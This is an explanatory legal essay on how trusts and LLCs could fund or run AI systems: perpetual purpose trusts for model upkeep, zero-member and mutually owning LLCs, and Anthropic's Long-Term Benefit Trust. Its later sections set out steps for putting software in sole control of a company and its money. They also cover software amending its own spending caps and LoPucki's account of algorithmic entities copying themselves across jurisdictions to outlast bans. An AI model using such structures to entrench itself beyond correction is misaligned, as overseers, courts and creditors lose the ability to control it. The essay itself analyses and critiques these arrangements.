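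The model could not be the trustee. Murphy notes that most states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve as trustees, and that nobody can sue software or hold it liable. He suggests making an LLC the trustee, with an operating agreement that requires its human manager to follow the model's directions. The model could also have a lesser role, from directing the trustee on certain matters to acting as a "living letter of wishes" that the trustee may ignore.

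Murphy describes the human manager as a safeguard against the model's errors. That safeguard is weak if the manager has to follow the model's directions, and letting the manager refuse them gives the manager the final say, which defeats the founder's purpose. The agreement would have to define when the manager may refuse, and beneficiaries and the manager could argue about that definition for as long as the trust lasts.

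English law would be hard to satisfy with a manager who simply obeyed. Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, goes through the duties of a trustee and finds that each stays with the human or company that holds the office:

- Trustees must use reasonable care and skill, and must make good losses that their carelessness causes.
- They may delegate some functions, but only to legal persons, so they cannot hand a discretion to software.
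- They must treat beneficiaries fairly, keep accounts and protect the property.
- They must take proper advice on investments, and a model's output does not count.

Brown also argues that trusteeship needs human judgment that AI lacks, citing *Lloyds Bank v Duker*, where a beneficiary entitled to 46/80ths of a company's shares asked for them directly. The court refused because a controlling stake is worth more per share, so the other beneficiaries would have lost out. Brown considers this judgment too subtle for AI, but that seems wrong, since calculating the extra value of control is a routine valuation problem. Brown's better argument is that somebody must be accountable for the decision and able to pay compensation if it was careless.

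*Trust Law and AI* (2024), a book chapter by Anselmo Reyes, takes the opposite view. Reyes thinks AI should be able to serve acceptably as a trustee, even of trusts that give the trustee wide discretion, and that legal reform can deal with the harder cases. By Brown's account, Reyes would appoint human "protectors" to assist the AI and use contract claims to deal with programming errors. Such claims might compensate beneficiaries if the software's supplier still existed and had money, but that is doubtful over the centuries a perpetual trust is meant to last.

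### When the founder's model never dies

A settlor's written instructions cover only what she thought of. Her successors decide everything else, and their share of the decisions grows as the world changes. A settlor-trained AI model could keep deciding new questions as they arise. *The Fifth Inheritance*, an FFI Practitioner article about family businesses, points out that succession has always required one generation to stop making decisions so that the next could learn to make them.

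Whether this makes control by the dead more or less objectionable depends on the reason for objecting to it. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach note that some scholars worry about its economic consequences, while others, including the English Law Commission, worry about fairness between generations. A model that takes in new facts partly answers the economic worry, because the trust need not follow obsolete instructions. Those facts could even include details of descendants whom the founder never met, which weakens the judges' original reason for the limit. But the model makes the unfairness worse, because the living would have to obey a system that could respond on the founder's behalf to each new attempt to get round her wishes.

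The model would also probably stop reflecting the founder's own judgment. Its training data would end with her life, so after a century most of its answers would concern things she had never heard of, and nobody could check them with her. The trust would have to move the model to new hardware and probably rebuild it on newer models, and each rebuild might change its answers. Whoever did that work could gain considerable control over the fund. Tax is a more immediate risk. Murphy warns that if the model gives the founder too much control, the authorities might treat the trust as part of her taxable estate, which would remove the main reason most people create dynasty trusts.

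A settlor-trained model would also influence how much the trust spends on running it. English law bars trustees from letting their own interests conflict with their duty, but a model is not a trustee and owes no duty. The beneficiaries could still sue the LLC or its manager if the bills became excessive. That protection would weaken as the family grew, because each beneficiary's share of the loss would shrink. Split equally among 114,500 beneficiaries, a million dollars in wasted computing comes to less than nine dollars each.

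## Purpose trusts for the upkeep of an AI system

A purpose trust has no beneficiary, so somebody else must be able to take the trustee to court. For most of two centuries, English judges refused nearly all such trusts because nobody could do this. Several legislatures have since let the settlor, the person who creates the trust, appoint an enforcer to hold the trustee to the trust's terms. The settlor can then leave money directly for the upkeep of an AI system, and in a few places the trust can last forever.

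### Why courts refused trusts that nobody could enforce

In the leading case, *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a will left money to the bishop to spend on "benevolence and liberality", words too broad to make the gift a charity. Sir William Grant ruled that a trust needs somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance", and this one had nobody. Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805, and the money went to the next of kin.

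Charities have no beneficiaries in this sense either, but the Attorney General can sue to enforce them. Private purpose trusts had no equivalent enforcer. In 1952 the court in *Re Astor* struck down a trust for good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers, partly because no one could enforce it, as ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* explains. A few years later George Bernard Shaw's bequest for a new forty-letter alphabet failed too.

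Scholars still disagree about how firm the rule is. Brown and Iwobi's *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* cites a count of 65 English cases that upheld purpose trusts, 52 of them in the higher courts. On one reading of *Morice*, the trust failed because its purpose was too vague. A trust to pay one AI system's hosting bill might then survive, since that purpose is much clearer than "liberality". David Hayton reads Grant's requirement of "somebody" literally and argues that this person need not be a beneficiary. Lionel Smith answers that duties owed to beneficiaries are the core of a trust, and that a trust without them can become a way to shield property. Brown and Iwobi side with Hayton but want a statute, which seems wise given how often English courts have said the opposite.

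### Horses, graves and the court's power over surplus money

The courts made some exceptions. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man left £50 a year to maintain his favourite horse. According to The Student Lawyer, the court upheld the gift because the residuary legatee, who would receive any money the horse did not need, could enforce it. The legatee therefore had more reason to monitor the spending than to keep the horse alive.

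English law also tolerates trusts for graves. *Purpose Trusts*, a guide for will writers, says that a grave trust is void if it is meant to last indefinitely but valid if it stops after 21 years. Pet trusts usually have the same limit, so the guide advises owners of tortoises, which can live much longer, to make other arrangements. The 125-year period in England's 2009 Act does not apply to purpose trusts, which remain under the older limit of a life in being plus 21 years.

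American courts often treated gifts for pets as "honorary" trusts, which a trustee could carry out but nobody could enforce. The tobacco heiress Doris Duke left $100,000 in such a trust for her pets in 1993. The ABA Journal reports that all fifty states now have laws allowing pet trusts.

The Uniform Trust Code covers trusts for animals in section 408 and trusts for other purposes in section 409. According to the drafters' comment, reproduced on animallaw.info, the two sections make honorary trusts valid and enforceable. Missouri's version of section 408, *Creation of trust, care of living animals*, covers only animals alive during the settlor's lifetime and ends the trust when the last of them dies. The settlor or the court can appoint an enforcer, and anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint or remove one.

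Courts can also reduce the amount left in a pet trust. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, tried to leave $12 million to her Maltese dog, Trouble, but a judge reduced this to $2 million (Cheong, *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, 2026). Glassman's *Making Pet Trusts Instruments of Settlors and Not of Courts* proposes deleting the provision on excess funds from the model law, so that the settlor's chosen amount would stand.

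An AI system is not an animal, so a trust for its upkeep would normally fall under section 409. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, which follows the standard form, the settlor or the court appoints someone to enforce the trust. Nobody can enforce it for more than 21 years, although a family trust in Minnesota can run for 500. If a court finds that the fund is larger than its purpose requires, the excess returns to the settlor or the settlor's successors, unless the terms of the trust direct it elsewhere.

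States have changed the time limit more readily than the rule on excess money. The Arizona Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* replaces 21 years with 90. Wyoming's clause, as published by FindLaw (2024), has no time limit, but a court can still find that the trust holds excess money. The standard wording only bars enforcement of the trust after 21 years, so a willing trustee might arguably carry on. The Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* keeps the 21-year limit but ends the trust outright at that point and lists who receives the money.

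### Delaware, Cayman and Scotland

Delaware's law on purpose trusts developed from its cemetery law. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 312* renamed the part of the state code headed "Cemeteries" to "Trusts for Cemeteries and Other Noncharitable Purposes". Section 3556 now validates a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", and it contains no time limit and no rule on excess funds.

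The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote section 3556 in August 2025. A settlor can now give the enforcer exclusive standing, so that nobody else can sue to enforce the trust. By default, the enforcer is a fiduciary, with a legal duty to act loyally for the trust, and a person with a particular interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The settlor can waive either rule. A settlor who used all three options would leave a trustee and an enforcer who answered to almost nobody else, so the two could agree to pay themselves generously for a very long time.

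The enforcer's post could also become difficult to fill. Another Delaware act, signed in July 2026, lets beneficiaries fill vacant trust offices, including the enforcer's, when the trust's terms provide no workable method. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) calls such vacancies an "all-too common problem". But a pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries to use the new power. The Court of Chancery can still appoint an enforcer if someone notices the vacancy and asks it to.

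The Cayman Islands passed its Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law, known as STAR, in 1997. A STAR trust can be for people, purposes or both, and the right to sue belongs to its enforcer. These trusts are exempt from the rule against perpetuities and have no size limit.

Scotland used STAR as a model for its Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024, but calls the enforcer a "supervisor". Brown and Iwobi explain that the supervisor has a beneficiary's rights to see documents and go to court, owes fiduciary duties, and cannot also be the trustee. Anyone with an interest in the purpose can also apply to the court. Scotland never had the rule against perpetuities, and the Act removes Scotland's limits on accumulation, which were like those Parliament adopted after Thellusson's death.

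While the Scottish scheme was still a bill, the legal scholar Alexandra Braun warned that it could create funds that are effectively unowned, because they have no beneficiaries and neither the settlor's creditors nor the trustee's can reach them. It is also unclear to whom a supervisor owes those fiduciary duties, or what happens if the supervisor does nothing. Brown and Iwobi reply that a court can redirect the money if changed circumstances make the purpose impossible, unlawful or inappropriate. A court might be able to use that power against a fund that had far outgrown its purpose, but the Act does not define when a fund is too large.

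| Law | Who can enforce | Longest life | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, pets and graves | Whoever receives the remainder | Usually 21 years | None |
| Uniform Trust Code section 408, animals | Enforcer | Life of the last animal | Court can release any excess |
| Section 409 in Minnesota | Enforcer | 21 years | Court can release any excess |
| Section 409 in Arizona | Enforcer | 90 years | Court can release any excess |
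| Section 409 in Wyoming | Enforcer, trust adviser or protector | None stated | Court can release any excess |
| Delaware section 3556 | Enforcer, who may have exclusive standing | None stated | None stated |
| Cayman STAR | Enforcer | None | None |
| Scotland's 2024 Act | Supervisor, or someone with an interest in the purpose | None | None, but a court can redirect the fund |

### Crawford's case for limits

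Crawford's June 2026 article is the most direct treatment of these trusts so far. Her claim that the law "most likely" permits the perpetual maintenance of AI companions is right for Delaware and probably for Cayman, but if "perpetual" is read literally, it is wrong for Minnesota and Illinois, where the enforcer's power ends after 21 years. A founder can usually avoid this limit by choosing a trustee in Delaware, as family settlors have done since the 1990s.

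In some places, a trust to maintain an AI system could also fail under a rule against capricious purposes. *A Will for Willa Cather* (Simmons, 2018), which designs a purpose trust to keep a novelist's letters private, lists this among the rules that might defeat such a trust, along with the rules against perpetuities and accumulations. A judge could apply it if they thought it absurd to spend millions running a chatbot for nobody. The spending would be harder to call capricious if a child or a business still relied on the system.

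Crawford treats the beneficiary principle as a way to make trusts enforceable. She therefore sees the spread of purpose trusts as a systematic response to real shortcomings in the old rule, with trusts for AI companions as a limiting case.

An enforcer can oversee a purpose trust, but Crawford still objects to such trusts. She thinks trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes, at the expense of people with rights. In her view, trustees gain discretion and wealth goes to whatever purposes a rich person chose. She draws on feminist legal theory and on law and political economy, which studies how legal rules distribute wealth and power. She is not a habitual critic of long trusts. Her paper *Who Is Afraid Of Perpetual Trusts?* (Crawford, 2012) described academics' attacks on them as a "virtual pile-on".

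She wants the law to limit the duration and resources of purpose trusts, impose stricter fiduciary duties, require more oversight, and reclassify and rename the trusts. Delaware lacks strong safeguards of this kind. It lets a settlor waive the enforcer's fiduciary duty and exclude outsiders from court, and section 3556 sets no limit on time or money. Writers such as Matthew Harding, whom Brown and Iwobi discuss, make the opposing case. Harding argues that purpose trusts increase personal freedom by letting people design arrangements that ordinary trusts cannot provide. That is a decent argument for allowing purpose trusts but a much weaker one for letting them last forever, because the settlor whose freedom is at stake will be dead for most of a perpetual trust's life.

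Crawford's caps matter most if the concern is how much AI systems might come to hold. An enforcer can make a trustee spend $10 billion as the founder wanted, but cannot object that $10 billion is too much. Only the excess-funds rule in sections 408 and 409 comes close to such caps.

### Trusts for the frozen

Crawford lists trusts for cryopreserved remains among those the law already permits. These trusts pay to keep a body frozen after death in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. They resemble trusts for AI systems because they maintain something that cannot own property now but might be able to later.

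A cryonics trust can pay for storage, which is an ordinary purpose with a fairly predictable cost. It can also promise the fund to the frozen person on revival. The common-law rule against perpetuities would void that promise, because it is a contingent interest and revival might come 300 years from now. The frozen person cannot serve as the measuring life because they are legally dead.

A founder could write the same sort of promise for an AI system, with the trustee paying for its upkeep now and handing over the capital if the law ever recognises the system as a person. At common law, the gift of capital fails for the same reason, unless the founder adds a deadline within the perpetuities period. It may well be valid in states that have repealed the rule. If so, the repeal that bankers wanted for family trusts would also let AI systems receive large sums on the day they became legal persons.

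In *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, Crawford (2026) argues that trust law can already accommodate embryos as beneficiaries, using its standard tools for future and contingent interests. But she worries about trusts where an interest may never attach to any identifiable person, while trustees and stand-ins run everything and few people know the trust exists. An AI system's claim would be weaker than an embryo's, because an embryo becomes a legal person at birth under current law, while an AI system could become one only if a legislature or court changed the law.

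An AI system that has been switched off, with its weights in storage, is the closest match to a frozen body. Storing the weights costs far less than running the model, so a modest fund could pay for it almost indefinitely. A large fund with no other expenses could keep growing, because storage would use very little of its money.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At least one AI company already uses a Delaware purpose trust, though not to look after an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public mission alongside profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to hold the company to that mission. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describe it in detail in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

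The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original 2023 design, they would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. The shares carry only a very small financial claim, so the trust could come to control the board of a very valuable company while having little to accumulate.

The trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. A separate Delaware institution handles a few administrative tasks so that the state's law applies.

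The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They have money, lawyers and a strong interest in what the trustees do, which makes them much more formidable enforcers than a founder's old friend. But they mainly want to protect the business, so they might well sue trustees who harmed it for the sake of the mission. It is harder to imagine the company suing because the trustees were too lenient with it.

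A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe. It lets living people change the terms, which a founder who wanted permanent upkeep for an AI system would probably try to prevent.

The trust also shows why a cap on assets would limit power only partly, because its property would be worth less than the property in many pet trusts.

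### A $10 million trust that pays a hosting bill

Suppose a founder dies and leaves $10 million to keep one AI system running. A bank is the trustee, an old friend is the enforcer, and a cloud company charges $300,000 a year to host the system.

The bank signs the hosting contract because the trust cannot. A common-law trust is a relationship, not a legal person, although tax law and some other rules treat it as one (Hofri-Winogradow, *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?*, 2026). The cloud company would therefore normally sue the bank for unpaid bills. A cautious bank would write into the contract that it will pay only out of the trust fund. It might also have an LLC owned by the trust sign the contract instead. An Illinois bill would expressly allow a new kind of purpose trust to own an LLC (LegiPlex, *Illinois Senate Bill SB0264*, 2025).

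If the bank spends the money on something else, the enforcer can sue, but the AI system cannot. In Delaware, the cloud company does not become a beneficiary merely by receiving the trust's payments, so it cannot complain if the bank moves the system to a cheaper host.

Other people may have a stake in the system. Cheong imagines an ageing novelist who wants his AI companion to keep caring for his adopted son after the novelist dies. In Delaware, the son could probably ask the court to appoint or replace an enforcer, unless the trust's terms removed that right.

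A trust also gives anyone harmed by the system a bank and a fund to pursue, though the bank may not be liable. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that earns its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper suggests letting courts "arrest" the software, much as maritime law lets them seize a ship.

A court applying section 409 would have to decide how much of the $10 million the purpose requires and how much is surplus. Suppose the fund earns 5% a year after inflation, with no tax or fees, and the first $300,000 falls due after a year. The table shows how much capital the trust needs on the first day.

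| Hosting bill after inflation | For 21 years | For 90 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% a year | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Stays level | $3.8 million | $5.9 million | $6.0 million |
| Rises 2% a year | $4.6 million | $9.3 million | $10.0 million |

With a 21-year limit, as in Minnesota, more than half of the fund is surplus in every case. Without a time limit, as in Wyoming, the surplus could be $8.8 million or nothing, depending on how the founder worded the purpose. The bill should fall as computing gets cheaper if the trust must run the same model at the same speed, but it may rise every year if the trust must keep the system as capable as its newest rivals.

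The excess-funds rule has a serious weakness as a cap on AI holdings. An AI system can use almost any amount of computing power, so a founder who asks for enough of it can make any sum look necessary. By contrast, a judge could put a sensible figure on the upkeep of the dog Trouble, whose needs were limited.

In Delaware, nobody needs to calculate the surplus until the trust ends. If the bill stayed level, the unspent income would compound, and after a century the fund would hold about $532 million in today's money, again before tax and fees. The enforcer would have no grounds to object if the trust's terms required the bank to reinvest the income.

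If the cloud company or another developer owns the model, the trust is only a customer, and the owner can retire the model. Cheong thinks a contract to keep an AI companion running is probably lawful, but notes that the provider can alter or end the companion. OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026 despite the distress of users who had grown attached to it. If the provider broke a long contract, the bank would probably get compensation, but it might not get the model back. The founder would do better to obtain a copy of the weights and the right to run them, or to choose a model whose weights are public.

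Without the weights, the bank has $10 million and nothing to spend it on. Under section 409, all of it appears to be excess and by default goes to the founder's heirs, who would profit from the model's retirement. In Scotland, a court could redirect the money to something in the spirit of the original purpose, perhaps a successor model. Delaware is stricter. According to Counsel Stack's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026), a change of purpose must go through the section it describes or through a formal modification of the trust, which by default needs the consent or written non-objection of every serving enforcer.

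Whether a successor counts as the same system depends partly on what the founder was trying to save. Cheong points out that a companion's memories usually sit outside the model, in stored conversations and summaries that the software feeds to it when needed. The bank could move those records to a new model. Some users would accept the result as the companion they knew, but others would not, so the trust's terms should specify in advance whether it counts as the same system.

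Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly. If the trust's purpose covers every copy, a hundred copies would cost $30 million a year and the fund would be gone within months. The bank would have to choose which of the identical copies to support, and none of them could sue. Section 408 avoids this problem with animals by covering only those alive during the settlor's lifetime. A founder could likewise limit the trust to the copy running at her death, but that copy, unlike a dog, would not eventually die and end the trust.

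Copies that other people pay for create the opposite problem. If thousands of customers are running the same weights, the heirs could argue that the system will survive without the trust and ask the court for the whole $10 million.

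## The zero-member limited liability company

A zero-member LLC is a company that has lost its last member and acts as software directs. A trust for an AI system usually leaves somebody with a reason to go to court, such as an enforcer or heirs who want the surplus. The idea behind the zero-member LLC is that a company with no owner that owned the $10 million outright might leave nobody with such a reason.

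In 1986, Meir Dan-Cohen published a story about a company like this, which Reyes (2021) retells in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. The Personless Corporation, a widget maker, goes public, buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands its management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status would hardly change. It could still enforce its contracts, and it would keep giving money to local charities and to politicians who favoured its business.

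Dan-Cohen wanted to test theories about corporate personhood, while Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, wanted to know whether a lawyer could set up such a company in practice. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) proposed the LLC as a legal form for software that already ran by itself, such as a program managing a network of vending machines.

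### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the technique as follows:

1. A founder files the usual papers with a state to form an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the hardware that the software needs and any intellectual property in it. In our example, she would also transfer the $10 million.
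4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

Nobody inside the LLC can then overrule the software. Creditors can still sue the LLC, regulators can still fine it, and the state can still try to dissolve it.

Step 2 raises a question of contract law. Lauren Scholz, another legal scholar, has suggested that a contract that defers to software in an open-ended way may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the drafter can make this one as definite as necessary. Bayern seems right, because an agreement to do whatever a named program outputs is quite precise about how to determine future decisions, even though it leaves the decisions themselves open.

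The software doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern's examples include a simple broker of cloud storage. The company would need some way to respond to lawsuits, because a court can rule against a defendant that never answers. Before she leaves, the founder could put a lawyer on retainer with power only to defend the company.

The founder may also unintentionally keep a claim on the company's money. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, quotes a default rule that divides an LLC's distributions among "members and dissociated members" (those who have left). Unless the operating agreement overrides this rule, the founder can still receive distributions after she withdraws. If the agreement overrides it without naming another recipient, the company has no residual claimant.

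### The 90-day clause

Many states base their LLC statutes on a model law, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. On its own, this clause would end the founder's plan about three months after she withdrew.

Bayern answers that the founder can change the clause. Section 105(c) of the uniform act lists the mandatory rules, and the rest are defaults that apply only if the operating agreement does not replace them. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that the list protects a court's power to dissolve an LLC for reasons such as fraud, illegality or oppression, but omits the 90-day clause. Lawyers often infer that if a legislature lists some things, it meant to leave out the others. The drafters' official comment supports this inference, since it describes everything in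 section 701 except dissolution by a court or state officials as a default rule. So an operating agreement could apparently change 90 days to 900 years, or drop the clause.

New York's statute comes closer to saying so outright. It gives an LLC without members 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement", but this is a deadline for the last member's legal representative to agree to continue the company and to bring in a new member. Section 18-801 of Delaware's LLC Act has a similar clause, with a default of 90 days that the agreement can also change. Delaware also has a general policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", which supports Bayern's argument. Still, both states wrote these clauses so that a company could replace a lost member, for example when a sole owner dies. A founder who set the deadline at 900 years would be using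 the clauses to avoid ever replacing a member.

Bayern considers Virginia the clearest case. Its statute lets an LLC begin with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave.

Even after dissolution, an LLC remains a legal person while someone winds it up by selling its assets and paying its debts. Bayern notes that this can take years and that people who are not members can do it, so software might run this stage too. That may extend the company's life, but a judge would likely object if it spent fifty years "winding up" while buying new servers.

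### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer attacked Bayern's reading in 2017 blog posts and later in the *Nevada Law Journal*. Bayern's 2019 essay is a reply and quotes the main objections.

Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so he argues that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC survive for 180 days with no members. He asks why a definition that allows 180 days would forbid a longer period.

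Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run an LLC. According to Bayern, the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC meets the requirement. Scherer points to the words "him or her" in New York's statute as a sign that legislators expected human managers. But companies have managed other companies for decades under similarly worded statutes.

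Bayern has the stronger arguments in these exchanges. He is also right that legislators have thought about LLCs without members, because the uniform act expressly allows "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. He admits that a company that has no members only until its first owner joins differs from one that software runs indefinitely.

Scherer argues more broadly that courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern answers with a variation on the sale of a house to a software-run LLC. The LLC buys the house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who owns it and sue. Bayern can't see what wrong they have suffered or what the judge should do.

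This example is less awkward for a court than Bayern suggests. A judge could let the sale stand, declare the LLC dissolved and appoint somebody to sell the house and pay the debts. It would be harder to decide who gets the remaining money if the agreement excludes the founder and names nobody else.

Fagan is more cautious than Bayern. He writes that entities without human managers are "likely prohibited", and that whether one could lawfully continue past 90 days "remains uncertain". In a long footnote, however, he calls the LLC a "surer path" than a corporation or a partnership and sets out the argument from section 105. These positions are compatible because the best available route may still fail. But Fagan gives several reasons in the footnote why an LLC might work, and says little in the main text about why it wouldn't.

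No court seems to have ruled on a zero-member LLC run by software. Bayern's 2019 argument rests on statutes and analogies, and Fagan still treats the question as open in 2026. The wording of the uniform act favours Bayern, but the evident purpose of the 90-day clause favours Scherer. A founder who used the technique today would be risking $10 million on which argument a judge found more persuasive. Legislators could settle the matter first, and Delaware's 2026 draft bill for AI-run companies would rule out memberless ones.

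### Two LLCs that own each other

Bayern proposes a fallback for states that require an LLC to have a member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives both the same operating agreement, which puts the software in control. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so the 90-day period never begins.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, calls Bayern's claim about memberless LLCs "questionable" but thinks the pair, which LoPucki calls a "dyad", is probably possible in all or nearly all American jurisdictions.

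This arrangement works less well with ordinary corporations. If a corporation controls another company that owns its shares, those shares normally cannot vote, because otherwise the directors could use them to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, since the operating agreements put the software in charge.

Cross-ownership lets the software alter the companies' rules. By default, an LLC's members can amend its operating agreement. A and B are each other's only member, and both do what the software directs. If the founder had capped each company's spending at $300,000 a year, the software could have each company vote to remove the other's cap. To prevent this, she would have to make the cap unamendable or require an outsider's consent to change it, which the uniform act allows.

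A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose agreement can change only if 990 of them agree. Eleven absentees could block any change, and to be safe the founder also pays twenty members to promise to vote no. In practice, four friends who support the project and agree to act only unanimously would probably be enough.

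LoPucki also tested whether a corporation needs human directors. Delaware's corporate statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided", so LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The state issued the charter, but this is weak evidence that the arrangement is valid, because officials accept filings without deciding whether every clause is valid. Fagan still maintains that a corporation's directors must be human.

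All these techniques require only one state to allow them. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, including who its members are. A founder in a state that doesn't allow them could form the LLC elsewhere, much as rich families choose South Dakota for their trusts.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

European company law is less permissive, mostly because it requires human directors. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues compare the American LLC with its nearest equivalents in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

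German lawyers have argued about memberless companies since 1915, when Max Hachenburg claimed that a GmbH, the German limited company, could continue to exist after losing all its members. This can happen by accident, for example if a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. The prevailing view now is that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections has been that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that capable software would weaken that objection. But German law also requires a GmbH's directors to be human, however capable the software is.

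The Swiss analysis comes mainly from Daniel Häusermann, who responded to Bayern in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* and contributed to the comparative paper. Swiss companies cannot own all their own shares, either directly or through a subsidiary, so neither the memberless company nor the mutually owned pair works under Swiss law. Every private company or foundation must also have humans on its highest governing body. Software could run the business day to day, but the directors might be liable for its decisions as if they had made them themselves.

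Unlike a limited liability company, a Swiss foundation never has members. It is a fund with its own legal personality that a founder dedicates to a purpose. However, its board normally needs at least three people, and a government authority supervises it permanently. It probably also needs to benefit somebody. A foundation that ran an archive for the public would qualify, but one that ran an AI system solely for the system's own sake might be invalid because it has no beneficiaries. English law has a similar objection to purpose trusts.

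In the United Kingdom, a company must have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) need not. An LLP must have two members, and both can be companies. If one member carries on alone for more than six months, that member becomes personally liable for debts. The legislation does not automatically dissolve an LLP if both members leave on the same day, but Bayern and colleagues doubted that such an LLP would last. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and with no members to sign its accounts, it would eventually default on its filings and the registrar could strike it off. Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation on the point and thought an LLP that kept two members would be safer.

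### LoPucki's case against algorithmic entities

LoPucki thinks Bayern's discovery is dangerous. LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as one that an algorithm controls without human participation, after its creator has lost the ability to modify it. People might launch one to raise money for terrorism, to carry out a charitable plan more faithfully than human trustees would, or out of curiosity. A founder might also want to avoid blame. If she gives the software only the goal of maximising profit and the entity later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that she intended the crime.

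Bayern had argued that memberless companies add little risk, because software can already do almost anything in law with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki's first reply is that having a company at all matters a great deal. Software that extorts a ransom in bitcoin can receive the payment without a company, but it needs an identity to rent a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier. A company provides a real identity, which avoids the constant risk of discovery that comes with a fake human one.

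LoPucki then gives three reasons why a company with no human in control is worse than one with a careless or criminal human:

- Most people stop somewhere, while software may be indifferent to the harm it causes.
- A government can threaten to imprison a human controller, but software has no such fear.
- Software can copy itself into a new company quickly. Delaware offered incorporation within an hour for $1,000.

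The argument about deterrence needs qualification, because software that needs money to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid fines. LoPucki accepts that threats might push such software away from particular methods, though they could not make it give up its goal. Imprisonment often fails to make people give up their goals too, but it keeps them from acting on those goals for a while.

LoPucki illustrates how copying helps by supposing that ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of passing a ban. If an entity has a copy in all ten, one copy will survive on average. But there is still about a 35% chance that no copy survives if the ten decisions are independent, and the chance is much higher if the legislatures are reacting to the same scandal.

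LoPucki doubts that governments will close the loophole, because they make money from selling company charters. These sales brought Delaware more than a quarter of its revenue in the mid-2000s. States have weaker reasons to protect zero-member LLCs, since so few people want one. But the states that compete for business owners tend to ask few questions about who controls a company, so officials might not know which companies to ban. Bayern also sees a problem with enforcement, because operating agreements are usually private and a founder could name a member who doesn't exist.

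When LoPucki wrote, the best candidate to run a complex business was a modified copy of IBM's Watson. Today's AI agents are far more capable, so the technical obstacle is smaller, but the legal question has changed little. Bayern's later book, *Autonomous Organizations*, presents companies without people as less frightening than they sound, according to a summary from the American Law Institute.

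LoPucki's argument is strongest against software that its founder has deliberately put beyond anyone's control. A founder who only wants to stop people from taking the $10 million has a simpler option.

### A purpose trust that owns the LLC

An LLC's member does not have to be human, so a founder can give the membership to the trustee of a perpetual purpose trust. The LLC then always has a member, so nobody needs to rely on Bayern's reading of the 90-day clause. LoPucki notes that American statutes let an artificial person be a member, and a bank acting as trustee would qualify. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already holds shares in a company in much the same way.

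The founder would form an LLC, put the $10 million and the model's weights into it, and write an operating agreement that makes the company act as the software directs. She would then create a Delaware purpose trust to own the LLC and keep the AI system running, with a bank as trustee and an old friend as enforcer. Finally, she would transfer her membership to the bank, which would become the sole member. If the bank resigned, a court could appoint another trustee.

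The table shows who would hold each power under the three arrangements, assuming the founder keeps the default rules except where stated.

| Power | Zero-member LLC | Two LLCs that own each other | LLC owned by a purpose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the money | Software | Software | Software |
| Change the operating agreement | Whoever the agreement names, perhaps nobody | Software, acting through each LLC | Bank, as far as the trust's terms allow |
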